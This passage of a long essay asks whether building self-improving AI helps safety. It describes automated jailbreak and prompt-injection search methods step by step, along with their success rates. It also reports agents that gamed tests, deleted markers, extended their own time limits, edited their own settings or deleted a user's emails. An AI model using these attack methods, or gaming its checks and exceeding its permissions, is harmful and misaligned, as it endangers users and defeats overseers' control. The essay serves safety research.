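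The most careful comparison so far shows a smaller effect than its headline result. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of personal assistants in which only one could revise its instructions, memory or tools. The self-evolving assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their partners failed none, but the researchers had rewritten tasks up to five times to find versions that only the self-evolving assistant failed. Across all the versions they tried, the self-evolving assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (about 32%) and their partners failed 833 (about 24%). This is a fairer estimate, although these tasks also came from a search for failures.

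The causes can be ordinary. In one example, an assistant wrote itself a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. The assistants did get better at their jobs, completing 47.2% of the tasks in the 720 tests compared with 35.7% for their partners, so a company that monitored only the quality of the work would have seen only an improvement.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined along every path of self-change it examined, though almost all the evidence concerns text and code. The exception is SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen. Its rate of unsafe actions on one test rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Nobody yet knows whether a system can stay safe through repeated changes with no human involved.

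Safety researchers had predicted part of this. As Das and colleagues point out, earlier work had found that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety. It was less obvious that a few pages of notes could have the same effect while the model stayed unchanged, and nobody could have known the size of the effect without running these systems and measuring it.

Shao and colleagues documented the decline in safety in systems that other people had built. For some of their results, they only had to download the finished models and test them against the originals. The builders could have noticed the decline too, but Shao and colleagues were looking for it. They observe that previous research on self-evolving agents had concentrated on making the agents more capable.

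### Flaws that later versions inherit

A failure matters more when later versions inherit it. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) imagine two coding agents that happen to find the same way around a permission check. One uses it and keeps no record. The other saves it as a skill, gets a good score, and uses it again. A model trained on the second agent's work may then learn the same shortcut. They caution that an isolated failure doesn't show that safety is drifting from one update to the next. Even the same failure in several descendants might have a common cause other than inheritance.

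Security researchers Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested directly whether agents inherit insecure habits, using systems they had not built. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, they ran the published code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, its successor Hyperagents and a similar system. They supplied practice tasks that encouraged an insecure habit, then checked whether later agents showed it in unrelated work. The attack succeeded on Hyperagents and the similar system without substantial changes to either. The habit often survived even when the agents went on to evolve on clean tasks.

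The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted until Roesner and Kohno rewrote one of its internal prompts. The original told agents to propose general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. Judging by its public comments, Zhang's team wrote it this way partly to discourage reward hacking. This favours builders, because a design choice made for one safety reason also gave some protection against a different danger. But outsiders discovered that protection by changing the prompt and seeing what happened.

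Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish results from self-improving systems from evidence about related systems and arguments about the future. They cite the Hyperagents experiment as a case in which later versions inherited a flaw. Most of the other evidence of declining safety comes from agents that change their memory or tools but not the procedure by which they improve, so it is only indirect evidence about recursive self-improvement.

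### What running the systems added

The table gives the answers for each case. In the second column, "in general" means someone had described the kind of failure but not the particular trick.

| Failure | Predicted in print? | Did someone have to run the system? | Could an outsider with the code have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures fall over to gain speed | In general | Probably | Yes, by watching them |
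| A GenProg candidate deletes the answer files | In general | Perhaps not, since the flaw was in the scoring code | Yes |
| Ofria's organisms stop copying when tested | In general | Probably | Yes, by comparing speeds inside and outside the test |
| A Darwin Gödel Machine agent deletes the markers | In general, and its builders tried to prevent it | Yes, to learn that their precautions failed | Yes, by repeating the run or reading the edits |
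| The AI Scientist extends its time limit | In general | Probably not | Yes |
| Self-evolving agents become less safe | In part | Yes, to learn by how much | Yes, and outsiders did |
| Later agents inherit an insecure habit | In general | Yes | Yes, and outsiders did |

Theorists deserve much of the credit for the second column. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues divided AI accidents into five categories, including reward hacking and harmful side effects. Their example of reward hacking was a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up and so makes new messes to clean. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, found that all five categories could arise when people evolve programs. Both papers appeared years before the Darwin Gödel Machine or the AI Scientist existed.

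By Lehman's account, however, nearly everyone who evolved programs had already run into reward hacking, and Sims's creatures were falling over more than twenty years before the 2016 list. If the theorists had talked to more of these people, they might have found their examples sooner.

Theorists had also described how an AI might learn goals that differ from the ones its training rewarded, and Ecoffet and colleagues drew on such work from 2019 for their account of agent incentives. None of the failures in the table clearly shows an AI learning such goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents all use the same unchanging language model, and the search favored the agent that deleted the markers because it scored well, whatever the model was trying to do. Ofria's organisms behaved deceptively without having any aims. Building open-ended systems has produced many examples of flawed incentives, which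 people already understood fairly well, but so far it has revealed little about the goals that open-ended search might give its agents.

Running the systems mostly added knowledge of the form each failure took. That knowledge is useful because engineers have to fix the particular thing that went wrong. Someone who knows only that measures get gamed doesn't know to vary the inputs to a test, or to keep an agent from editing the record that its examiners rely on. Researchers also learned something about how often failures occur, as in the comparison of 32% with 24%, though there are still few good figures of this sort. The best candidate for a new kind of failure is the insecure habit that persisted after its cause was gone, though earlier papers had raised the possibility of similar attacks.

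The claim that researchers can learn some things only by building is therefore partly right. Somebody must build and run a system before anyone can observe its failures, but in these cases the builder did not have to be a safety researcher. Outsiders were good at finding failures when they had the code, the money to run it and a reason to look. They would find it much harder with a system that a company kept secret. Someone inside the company would then have to look, though an auditor with full access might do as well as a builder.

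### The Feynman objection

Clune's 2019 paper contains a deeper objection. Clune applied Feynman's remark about creating and understanding to safety, and concluded that AI is probably safer if people know how to make it piece by piece. He expected people to eventually learn a good deal about what an AI-generating algorithm had produced, but thought this might take many years. He wrote that understanding the AI at around the time it becomes very powerful probably matters most for safety. He also expected these systems to surprise researchers more often as they grew more powerful and complex.

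If this is right, building an open-ended system may give researchers less insight than the argument for building requires. For example, Zhang and colleagues did not write the features that made the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent much better. They had to read the agent's edits to find out what those features were, as an outsider would.

The natural reply is that builders learn how the rules of a search affect its results, which is useful because the rules are the part they can change. Ofria learned that testing with fixed inputs selects for organisms that behave differently during tests, and that tracking whole lines of descent removes these organisms. Zhang and colleagues learned that agents cheat less when they can't see the checker. Neither discovery required understanding everything inside an organism or an agent.

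How far such lessons apply beyond a single run depends on how repeatable open-ended search is. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing this by running a search for a while, making several copies of it, and letting the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies ended up in similar places, the lessons of one run would probably hold for the next. If they ended up far apart, experience with one run might be a poor guide even to another run of the same program. Researchers could also vary the selection pressures to see which reliably steer the outcome.

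The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders have produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can reshape what evolution has made. But when Australians released cane toads to solve a problem, the toads caused ecological havoc and did not solve it.

The record of digital evolution suggests that builders learn real but narrow lessons. Peter Krcah, building on Sims's work, bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose above the ground. Some creatures did well by being tall towers that never moved. To rule this out, Krcah changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, but he was still surprised by what evolved next. Some of the new creatures improved nearly tenfold, and they too were very tall. Each was a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air.

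Builders did usually manage to fix the failures they found. Lehman and colleagues report that better scoring or a ban on certain behaviour eventually stopped every one of GenProg's tricks. But the builders got there by letting the program fail, fixing the problem and trying again, which is fine when the worst result is a simulated creature falling over. Zhang and colleagues are confident that their own experiments were never unsafe, but they accept that scaled-up versions could be. If builders have to see a failure before they can prevent it, they can't safely learn this way from a system whose first serious failure might be catastrophic.

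## Has open-ended search produced useful safety tools?

Clune's third reason for working on self-improving AI is that open-ended algorithms can make other AI safer. As evidence, Clune cites three methods that search automatically for surprising abilities and failures in existing models, so that developers can understand and fix the failures. Clune co-wrote the papers on Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play, and researchers at Meta, University College London and the University of Oxford wrote the Rainbow Teaming paper. If these methods work, people can find some of a model's weaknesses before release, when failures do less damage.

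### Rainbow Teaming

Developers often red-team a model, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. One kind of attack is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that a model gives harmful help it would normally refuse. Writing jailbreaks by hand is slow, and a program that searches only for the most effective jailbreaks tends to produce many versions of the same trick.

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used open-ended search to find adversarial prompts that were varied as well as effective. They adapted MAP-Elites, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune's 2015 algorithm, which keeps the best solution it has found of each of many kinds. Their archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, self-harm and terrorism, and ten attack styles, such as role play, slang and emotional manipulation. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found for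 one combination of category and style.

The program might fill the cell for fraud and misspellings like this.

1. The program picks a prompt at random from elsewhere in the grid, perhaps one that uses role play to ask for help planning a crime. It chooses the destination cell separately, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt twice, first to make it about fraud and then to add misspellings. If the result is too similar to the original, the program throws it away.
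3. The target, which is the model under test, answers the new prompt.
4. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced and picks the more harmful. The prompt behind that answer keeps the cell.

Suppose the current prompt in a cell gets a flat refusal and the new one gets a vague but unsafe answer. The program replaces the current prompt with the new one, which it can then use as a starting point for other cells, much as POET's easy courses prepared walkers for hard ones. The search found fewer successful attacks when it ignored past prompts, or when it varied prompts only within their own cells.

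After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid got unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, two of Meta's safety-trained models. For two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. These figures describe the best prompts a long search found, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. The models are also old and weak by today's standards.

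Samvelyan and colleagues then tried to fix the weaknesses they had found. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave them 1,500 prompts, and retrained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. On the 300 prompts from the other three runs, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, while the model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. That is still a large improvement on 92%, and it is a better guide than 0.3% to how the model would cope with a determined attacker, who would also look for new weaknesses.

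### Automated Capability Discovery

Rainbow Teaming looks for failures only in the categories that people put in the grid. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method meant to find abilities and failures that nobody had thought to look for. One model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject, which can be a copy of the same model. The scientist is given a sample of earlier tasks from an archive, proposes an interestingly different one, and writes the instructions and the scoring code. It also adjusts the difficulty based on how the subject does. Code checks answers to tasks with a single right answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest.

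With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter for novelty, at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but got three simple arithmetic operations in a row wrong. When told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not make the replacement. About a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end of the search. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the search produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them more abstract.

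Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results, and they considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To measure how far the automatic scoring agreed with people about the answers, the paper uses the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here $P$ is the share of answers marked correct by the automatic scoring that people also marked correct, and $R$ is the share of answers marked correct by people that the scoring also marked correct. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the result was 0.86. The automatic scoring was slightly too lenient. It also agreed less with people on very difficult tasks, which is unfortunate because a model's most worrying abilities may show up only on tasks that are hard to mark.

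The problem appears in one of the paper's own examples, in which GPT-4o had to describe an object from its front, side and top views. Read literally, the views can't belong to the same object, because it is 7 units tall from the front and 5 from the side. GPT-4o described an object anyway, and Lu and colleagues present its answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the method could reveal a new way around a model's safeguards, which developers could then fix, but most of the paper's examples, such as puzzles, ciphers and invented languages, concern competence rather than danger. They sensibly recommend using it alongside existing safety tests. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) tries to make such testing more efficient by estimating how well a model would do on untested abilities, then choosing the next test where the estimate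 is least certain.

### Foundation Model Self-Play

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model write programs for two opposing sides and improve each against the other. In one game, Car Tag, a fast car that turns badly chases a slower one that turns well. The best programs matched or beat several that people had designed. However, the model also wrote strong programs without feedback on how they did, possibly because its training data already covered this sort of problem.

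The other game, Gandalf, is closer to AI safety. GPT-4o-mini holds a password and an attacker tries to extract it. The game has seven levels of defence, from none to a combination of filters on both the question and the answer. Each attacker is a short program containing a prompt and a method for recovering the password from the reply.

The version of the search that kept a varied archive of good attackers beat levels 1 to 6, with median success rates between 70% and 100%. Without feedback, the language model scored 15% on levels 3 and 4 and 0% on levels 5 and 6. The search therefore found attacks that the model could not produce through repeated prompting alone. But a simpler version that kept improving a single attacker scored between 60% and 100% on the same six levels. Much of the gain seems to have come from feedback, which ordinary directed search also uses, rather than from variety.

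No attacker beat level 7, because none managed to disguise both the question and the answer. To get past the filter on answers, an attacker would ask for the password in encoded form, but such an open request triggered the filter on questions.

Dharna and colleagues then had the language model write new defences and tested them against 18 strong attackers from the earlier runs. Each defence also had to answer harmless questions, since one that blocked everything would be useless. Within ten rounds, the new defences stopped all 18 attackers. The version without feedback did too, so stopping these attackers didn't require open-ended search. The attackers also had no chance to adapt to the new defences. Rainbow Teaming's retrained model looked nearly invulnerable until somebody ran a new search against it, and a new search might have found attacks that beat these defences too.

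### From prompts to whole environments

Newer methods attack stronger models in more realistic settings. *RainbowPlus* (2025) reports more successful attacks than Rainbow Teaming with less computation. *T-MAP* (2026) keeps the grid of risks and styles but looks for prompts that lead an agent to do something harmful with its tools, rather than just write something harmful.

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) attacks models through whole conversations, because a model that refuses a direct harmful request may comply when the request arrives gradually. The program evolves plans that set an aim for each phase of a conversation, and a language model improvises the wording. Plans that get partway earn some credit, so the search can build on them. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the method succeeded with 35.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59.7% against GPT-5.4 and 94.3% against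 Qwen3-32B. It averaged 72.1% over four models, compared with 44.0% for the best earlier method. Developers can also read the archive of plans to see which kinds of harm a model's safety training has missed.

This sort of map is useful because it can show differences between models that a single safety score would hide. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) tested three companies' models and found different patterns of weakness. However, its search filled only 36 of the 216 cells in its grid, and an empty cell might mean either that a model is safe there or that the search missed a vulnerability.

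What an agent finds while working can also lead it to act unsafely. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent an ordinary task and searches for changes to the surrounding files, tools and stored memories that will cause unsafe behaviour. The task and the definition of unsafe behaviour stay the same throughout. Across 75 combinations of agent software and language model, 85.0% of attacks succeeded. In simple scenarios, changing the whole environment was only 1.8–2.7% more effective than changing instructions, but in the most complex ones it was 17.2–17.6% more effective. A developer who tests only prompts could therefore miss many of the failures that arise in long tasks.

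OpenAI has used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, or its forerunners in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker in *GPT-Red*. It specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI trained it against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and a defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. Training took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

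InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios and human testers in 13%. OpenAI's figures also show the newly trained GPT-5.6 failing on 0.05% of difficult direct injections. Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved".

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) provides independent support for training attackers and defenders together. Defenders that trained against a changing attacker were about 17% more robust than defenders that trained against a fixed one. GPT-Red is good evidence that automated attackers are useful in practice. It is related to Rainbow Teaming, but it relies on large-scale training of opponents against each other rather than on a grid of varied prompts.

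### When the judge is wrong

All these searches need a way to judge whether an attack worked. Samvelyan and colleagues compared judgments of 100 answers and found that people agreed with each other 83% of the time and with GPT-4 81%, so GPT-4 was about as reliable as another person. Automatic judgment was less reliable in cybersecurity, where the check counted every prompt as a success but human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the model.

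A search can also exploit flaws in its judge, which is a form of specification gaming. When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the judge that compared answers with a numerical score from a safety classifier, the search found prompts that did very well on that score but worse according to GPT-4. EvoFlint may have a similar problem, since it uses GPT-4o's ratings both to guide its search and to count its successes. Chen and colleagues instead use fixed code to check what the agent did, and a human audit found 99.3% of the sampled checks correct. Wallace and colleagues had to withhold reward from attacks that edited parts of a scenario that a real attacker couldn't reach.

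### Value to attackers

A tool that finds weaknesses can help whoever runs it. Samvelyan and colleagues withheld the instructions they gave the mutator, and argued that Rainbow Teaming suited criminals badly because it needed a lot of computation and could not easily target a particular request. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but EvoFlint starts from particular requests. Attacks also carry over between models. On average, prompts were about half as successful against other models as against their original target, and up to 66% of those made for Llama 3 worked on GPT-4o. A criminal could therefore search for attacks on a model that anyone can download, then use them on one that a company keeps on its own servers.

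Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could exploit weaknesses without reporting them, but think the safest course is to tell people about these methods and encourage research on using them safely. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a paper about GPT-Red but kept the model private because it works too well to release. Keeping it private probably favours defenders, since OpenAI can repair its models before criminals have an equally good attacker. But outside safety researchers can't use one of the best tools available and have to build their own.

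### Searching over tests and searching over AI systems

Clune is right that open-ended search can make AI safer. But most of these tools search through possible tests, while a self-improving system searches through possible versions of itself.

| System | What the search changes | What happens to the AI under test |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Prompts | Stays fixed, though people may retrain it afterwards |
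| Automated Capability Discovery | Tasks | Stays fixed |
| Foundation Model Self-Play, in Gandalf | Programs that attack or guard a password | The language model holding the password stays fixed |
| OpenART | The files, tools and memories around an agent | Stays fixed |
| GPT-Red | Attacker and defender models | The defenders learn during the search |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's own code | The agent changes, but the language model inside it stays fixed |

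An unexpected output from Rainbow Teaming is a prompt in a file, whereas one from the Darwin Gödel Machine is a new agent that can produce others. People who can handle such prompts safely may not be able to handle such agents, especially agents much more capable than today's.

Investors have already used work on a safety tool as a credential for building self-improving AI. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* announces the venture capital firm's investment in the company that Clune co-founded. It describes a system that will write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code, and it also mentions the founders' work on "rainbow teaming". One founder, Tim Rocktäschel, co-wrote the Rainbow Teaming paper. This is a good qualification for testing the company's models, but weaker evidence that anyone can keep a system safe while it rewrites itself.

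A system that keeps changing is also harder to test. Attacks found on one model can fail on another. Only 1% of those made for Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat 7B. An old archive of attacks may therefore miss the weaknesses of a new version, so testers have to repeat the search. A Rainbow Teaming run typically took about two days on a large cluster, so testing 80 new agents one after another would take more than five months, although more hardware would shorten this. A builder could make every new agent pass such a search before joining the archive of agents, but that would favour agents that behave well only when tested, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

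Supporters of building can reply that skill with search tools carries over to self-improving agents, because the two have similar parts. A researcher who has seen a search exploit flaws in its judge will expect a self-improving agent to do something similar. Dharna and colleagues also got some practice at containment. Some of their attackers tried to download extra models to help crack the password, and the sealed environment blocked the attempt. Safety tools have also borrowed ideas from open-ended systems. Automated Capability Discovery takes its filter for interesting tasks from *OMNI*, which chose tasks for training agents. Qiao and colleagues got the idea of using a language model to make the changes from AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs.

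This reply is partly right, but it also supports building only the testing tools. A researcher can learn about archives, judges and containment from Rainbow Teaming without building a system that improves itself. Qiao and colleagues could use an idea from AlphaEvolve without having built it, because its makers had published their work.

Lu and colleagues suggest that models could train on the tasks they invent, which would make a testing tool part of a self-improving system. GPT-Red is already a step in this direction. Wallace and colleagues expect stronger defenders to produce stronger attackers, and vice versa, in what they call a "self-improvement flywheel". OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's own summary, says that older ways of red-teaming don't scale and that its latest models have outgrown the usual robustness tests. If so, good defences may increasingly depend on models that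 train one another, and some safety researchers will need to know how to run that kind of training. But GPT-Red's training has a fixed aim, and the models in it can't rewrite the procedure that trains them, so its success isn't enough reason to build a system that rewrites itself to become more capable in general.

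## Do the people who build these systems set the field's norms?

A builder who sets the field's standards could make many other people's systems safer, which would matter much more than running one careful system. Advocates of building only hint at how this might happen. The most plausible route is copying. Researchers who want a self-improving agent usually start from a published one, whose makers have already decided where the agent runs, whether it can reach the internet and whether a person looks at its changes. Builders also review papers for conferences, where they can object to careless work, and they advise governments.

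Reviewing and advising are hard to trace. Reviewers usually work anonymously, and although Clune writes that he has given invited advice on AI risks to senior members or committees of the American, Canadian and European governments, he doesn't say what he recommended or whether anybody acted on it. He also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that urged humanity to prioritise AI safety. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is famous for his work on neural networks, so a researcher doesn't need to build open-ended systems to get that kind of attention. Copying is easier to trace, because researchers credit the work they build on.

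### Precautions that other builders copied

*OMNI*, the 2023 system in which a language model chose interesting tasks for an agent, shows how little a safety section can commit anyone to. Its introduction makes the benefits of more powerful AI conditional on solving the problems of safety and existential risk. A short appendix warns that open-ended algorithms may produce results that conflict with human values, and suggests using feedback from people or another AI to steer the choice of tasks away from danger. Zhang and colleagues left this for future research. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 invented tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen. Its instructions asked for tasks that were learnable, interesting and new, and did not mention safety. This was reasonable because mistakes in the simulated kitchen could do no real harm, but anyone who copied the instructions would also have left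 out safety.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which shares two authors with *OMNI*, describes precautions that others could copy. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. They limited each agent's running time and network access, let it change only its own code, and monitored the changes. They could also use the archive to trace a problem or go back to an earlier agent. They did not use the resulting agents for real software work, and they planned to release the code with sandboxing on by default.

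They were not the first to recommend this. *Gödel Agent* (2024), which describes another agent that rewrites itself, had already proposed sandboxes and clear limits on self-modification. Programmers had used sandboxes for untrusted code long before, so recommending them didn't require expertise in open-endedness.

Still, later builders did follow the example. *DARWIN* (2026), which describes a system that evolves the code of language-model agents, cites the Darwin Gödel Machine when explaining why agents need separate containers, a common kind of sandbox. Its own arrangement looks looser, because it keeps agents in separate folders alongside the script that controls them, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives each agent a temporary container and then destroys it. DARWIN prompts its agents not to open the script's folder, and people check by hand for damaging behaviour. The prompt is a weak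 barrier, since an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers it was instructed to leave alone.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) borrowed their safeguards more openly. They ran their agents in containers that had no network access and could read the host computer's files but not change them, "following the safety protocol" of earlier archive-based agents. They also warn that anyone who gives such an agent access to live systems should do a new safety review, but they did no dedicated safety audits of the agents they produced.

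They also built on the Darwin Gödel Machine's method. In their version, an agent can study how an agent from another branch of the family tree attempted the same task. The best agent solved 93.2% of 60 coding tasks, up from 50.8%. The precautions therefore spread along with a technique for making agents more capable.

The most elaborate safeguards come from an independent researcher working alone. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent with two parts. The agent can propose changes to its own prompts, tools, skills and notes. It cannot touch the scoring programs, the hidden tests, the archive or the budget. A gatekeeping program rejects any change that

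- alters more than 12 files;
- lowers the agent's score by more than a noise margin of 0.03, on either familiar or held-back tasks;
- makes the agent more than 1.5 times as expensive to run.

A change that raises the score by more than 0.3 must wait for human review, which is sensible because a sudden leap may come from cheating. Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round.

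Zhang and colleagues had suggested a similar design for the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an unchangeable part could evaluate and halt the rest. But Ganesan credits the idea of separating the two parts to general engineering practice, and the hidden tests to a different system, AIDE². Ganesan credits the Darwin Gödel Machine only for its rule for choosing parents, which helps the search find better solutions.

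A later builder may also drop a precaution, such as the human oversight that Zhang and colleagues listed among theirs. In Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, an agent chooses a research problem and writes the program that scores the answers. Three automatic checks replace the person who would otherwise approve that program. Ganesan ran this mode three times, for less than ten dollars each. In one run the program scored answers in the wrong direction, and none of the checks caught the mistake.

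These few papers suggest that builders mostly copy the precautions that protect their own experiments. An agent that damages the computer or edits its own score ruins the results, so every builder has a reason to use a sandbox and guard the scoring program. Testing the finished agents for dangerous behaviour costs money and doesn't improve the score, so it is easier to skip. A safety-minded builder could make such tests normal by publishing cheap, reusable ones, but so could someone who only tests agents.

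Copied precautions can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues considered their experiments safe partly because the best models of the time were limited. Their agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves, while Ganesan's agents ran on the far more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. A sandbox that could contain the older model might not contain the newer ones, and a researcher who only copies the set-up won't discover this until something escapes.

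### Rules from people who put safety first

Researchers can also propose norms without building these systems. In *Position* (2026), Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. This version of their 2025 paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Four of the five authors work at CISPA, a German centre for information security, and the fifth at AI institutes in Tübingen. They present no open-ended system of their own in the paper, so they are theorists in this debate.

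Safety researchers and the people who build open-ended systems have influenced each other. Sheth and colleagues use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper cites the 2025 version of Sheth and colleagues' argument when it warns that repeated self-modification could make an agent too complicated for people to understand or control.

Sheth and colleagues divide the risks into seven groups.

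| Risk | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Some later outputs will be harder to foresee, including harmful ones | An agent running on OpenClaw, a popular agent program, began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first |
| Creativity at the expense of control | Without a fixed goal, a system is hard to steer | Guidance written for an early version may not work on a later one |
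| Misalignment | The system's values may differ from people's, or drift away from them | An OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own settings, and people noticed the effect only two weeks later |
| Poor traceability | People can't easily reproduce a result or find its cause | A small early change may send two runs in different directions |
| Wasted resources | A long run may produce little of use | FunSearch, a program that searches for algorithms, took about a million rounds to find a new method for packing bins |
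| Harm to society | Discovery may outpace people's ability to understand and govern it | Nobody may be clearly responsible when a system does something its makers did not design |
| Trade-offs | Speed, novelty and safety pull against one another | OpenClaw's registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it |

This list is useful, although some of it applies to AI in general. Any large project can waste money, and any agent with a limited memory might forget an instruction. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that current agents such as OpenClaw are only forerunners of fully open-ended systems. They overstate the last risk by claiming that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. Fixing a bug that lets agents corrupt their own files could make a search faster and safer without making its results less original.

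They make recommendations to nearly everyone involved. Funders should urge and pay open-endedness researchers to address the risks. Those researchers should treat safety as a critical part of their work, and safety researchers should study open-ended systems in particular. Governments should require audits of sufficiently capable systems. Companies should test their oversight and guardrails rigorously, and assess catastrophic risks together with outside bodies. The public should also have a say in deployment decisions.

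They also suggest technical measures. Automatic monitors that use little compute could screen every output and pass suspicious ones to monitors that use more, or to people. A "complexity budget" could limit how much each new output may differ from the last, so that people can keep up. Testers could attack the whole process as it runs, not just one finished model.

Most of this is good advice, but a builder or regulator could not apply it as written. Nobody knows how capable "sufficiently capable" is, or what units a complexity budget would use. The paper's formal definition of safety has the same problem. An output is acceptably safe at time $t$ if

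$$\mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t] \le \epsilon.$$

Here $A_{t'}$ is an output the system will produce at a later time $t'$, $h$ measures the harm that output does, and $M_t$ is the observer's knowledge at time $t$. The harm the observer expects must stay below a threshold, $\epsilon$. Sheth and colleagues don't say how to measure the harm or where to set the threshold. Ganesan's limits of 12 files and 0.3 points are crude and apply to only one system, but a program can enforce them.

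They also leave unclear how much they want builders to stop doing. Near the beginning, they say people must address the risks "before further development". Later they deny wanting broad limits on development, and the title mentions only deployment. A builder could agree with the title and continue the same work, as long as nobody outside the laboratory used the results.

### Recursive Superintelligence

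Recursive Superintelligence, the company Clune and Tim Rocktäschel co-founded, gives safety-minded builders an unusually good chance to show what norms they would set. It came out of secrecy in May 2026 (The Decoder, *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*). In its launch announcement, the company called AI that recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms the "fastest path to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. It plans to automate AI research first and then other sciences.

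In his essay, Clune promises that the company will prioritise safety and alignment, expand that work as the technology becomes more powerful, and keep developing tools that find and fix failures. He seems sincere, and writes that he has lost sleep over the risks for years. But he does not say in the essay how many people at the company work on safety, which tests a system must pass, or what result would make the company stop, so another company could make the same promises without changing how it works.

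In October 2026, Recursive released its first model, Flint, a free coding model small enough to run on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and AI agents built it from scratch in under four months. They used the Eureka Machine, the company's system for automating AI research. The system proposes ideas, implements and tests them, and uses the results to decide what to try next. It follows several directions at once and builds on earlier experiments, much as an archive-based search does.

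The Eureka Machine contributed to nearly every part of Flint. It started with a design with 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, of which 3 billion were active at a time. After trying alternatives, it settled on a design with 40 billion parameters and only 2.5 billion active, which seemed likely to give the best combination of speed and coding ability. Once the team had trained Flint, the machine compressed it by storing the output layer at very low precision, which engineers usually avoid, and added another round of training to recover the lost accuracy. The compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the original.

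The machine also wrote specialised code for running Flint on particular chips. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reports Nvidia's statement that this code made Flint 55% faster on its RTX Spark computers, which gives Recursive's claims some outside support. Recursive wants a research process that improves with each model it produces. With Flint, it has shown one round of that process, in which AI did much of the work of building another AI.

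Recursive's account of how it built and tested Flint has much less about safety. The benchmarks measure coding, instruction following and speed, but not whether Flint will help someone write malicious software. The account describes the Eureka Machine's successes but no failures or attempts to cheat, and it doesn't specify which parts of itself the machine can change or who reviews its work. The testers did take one precaution against cheating, which protects the score, as with the academic systems. In a test that allowed internet access, they counted a solution as a failure if Flint had found it online.

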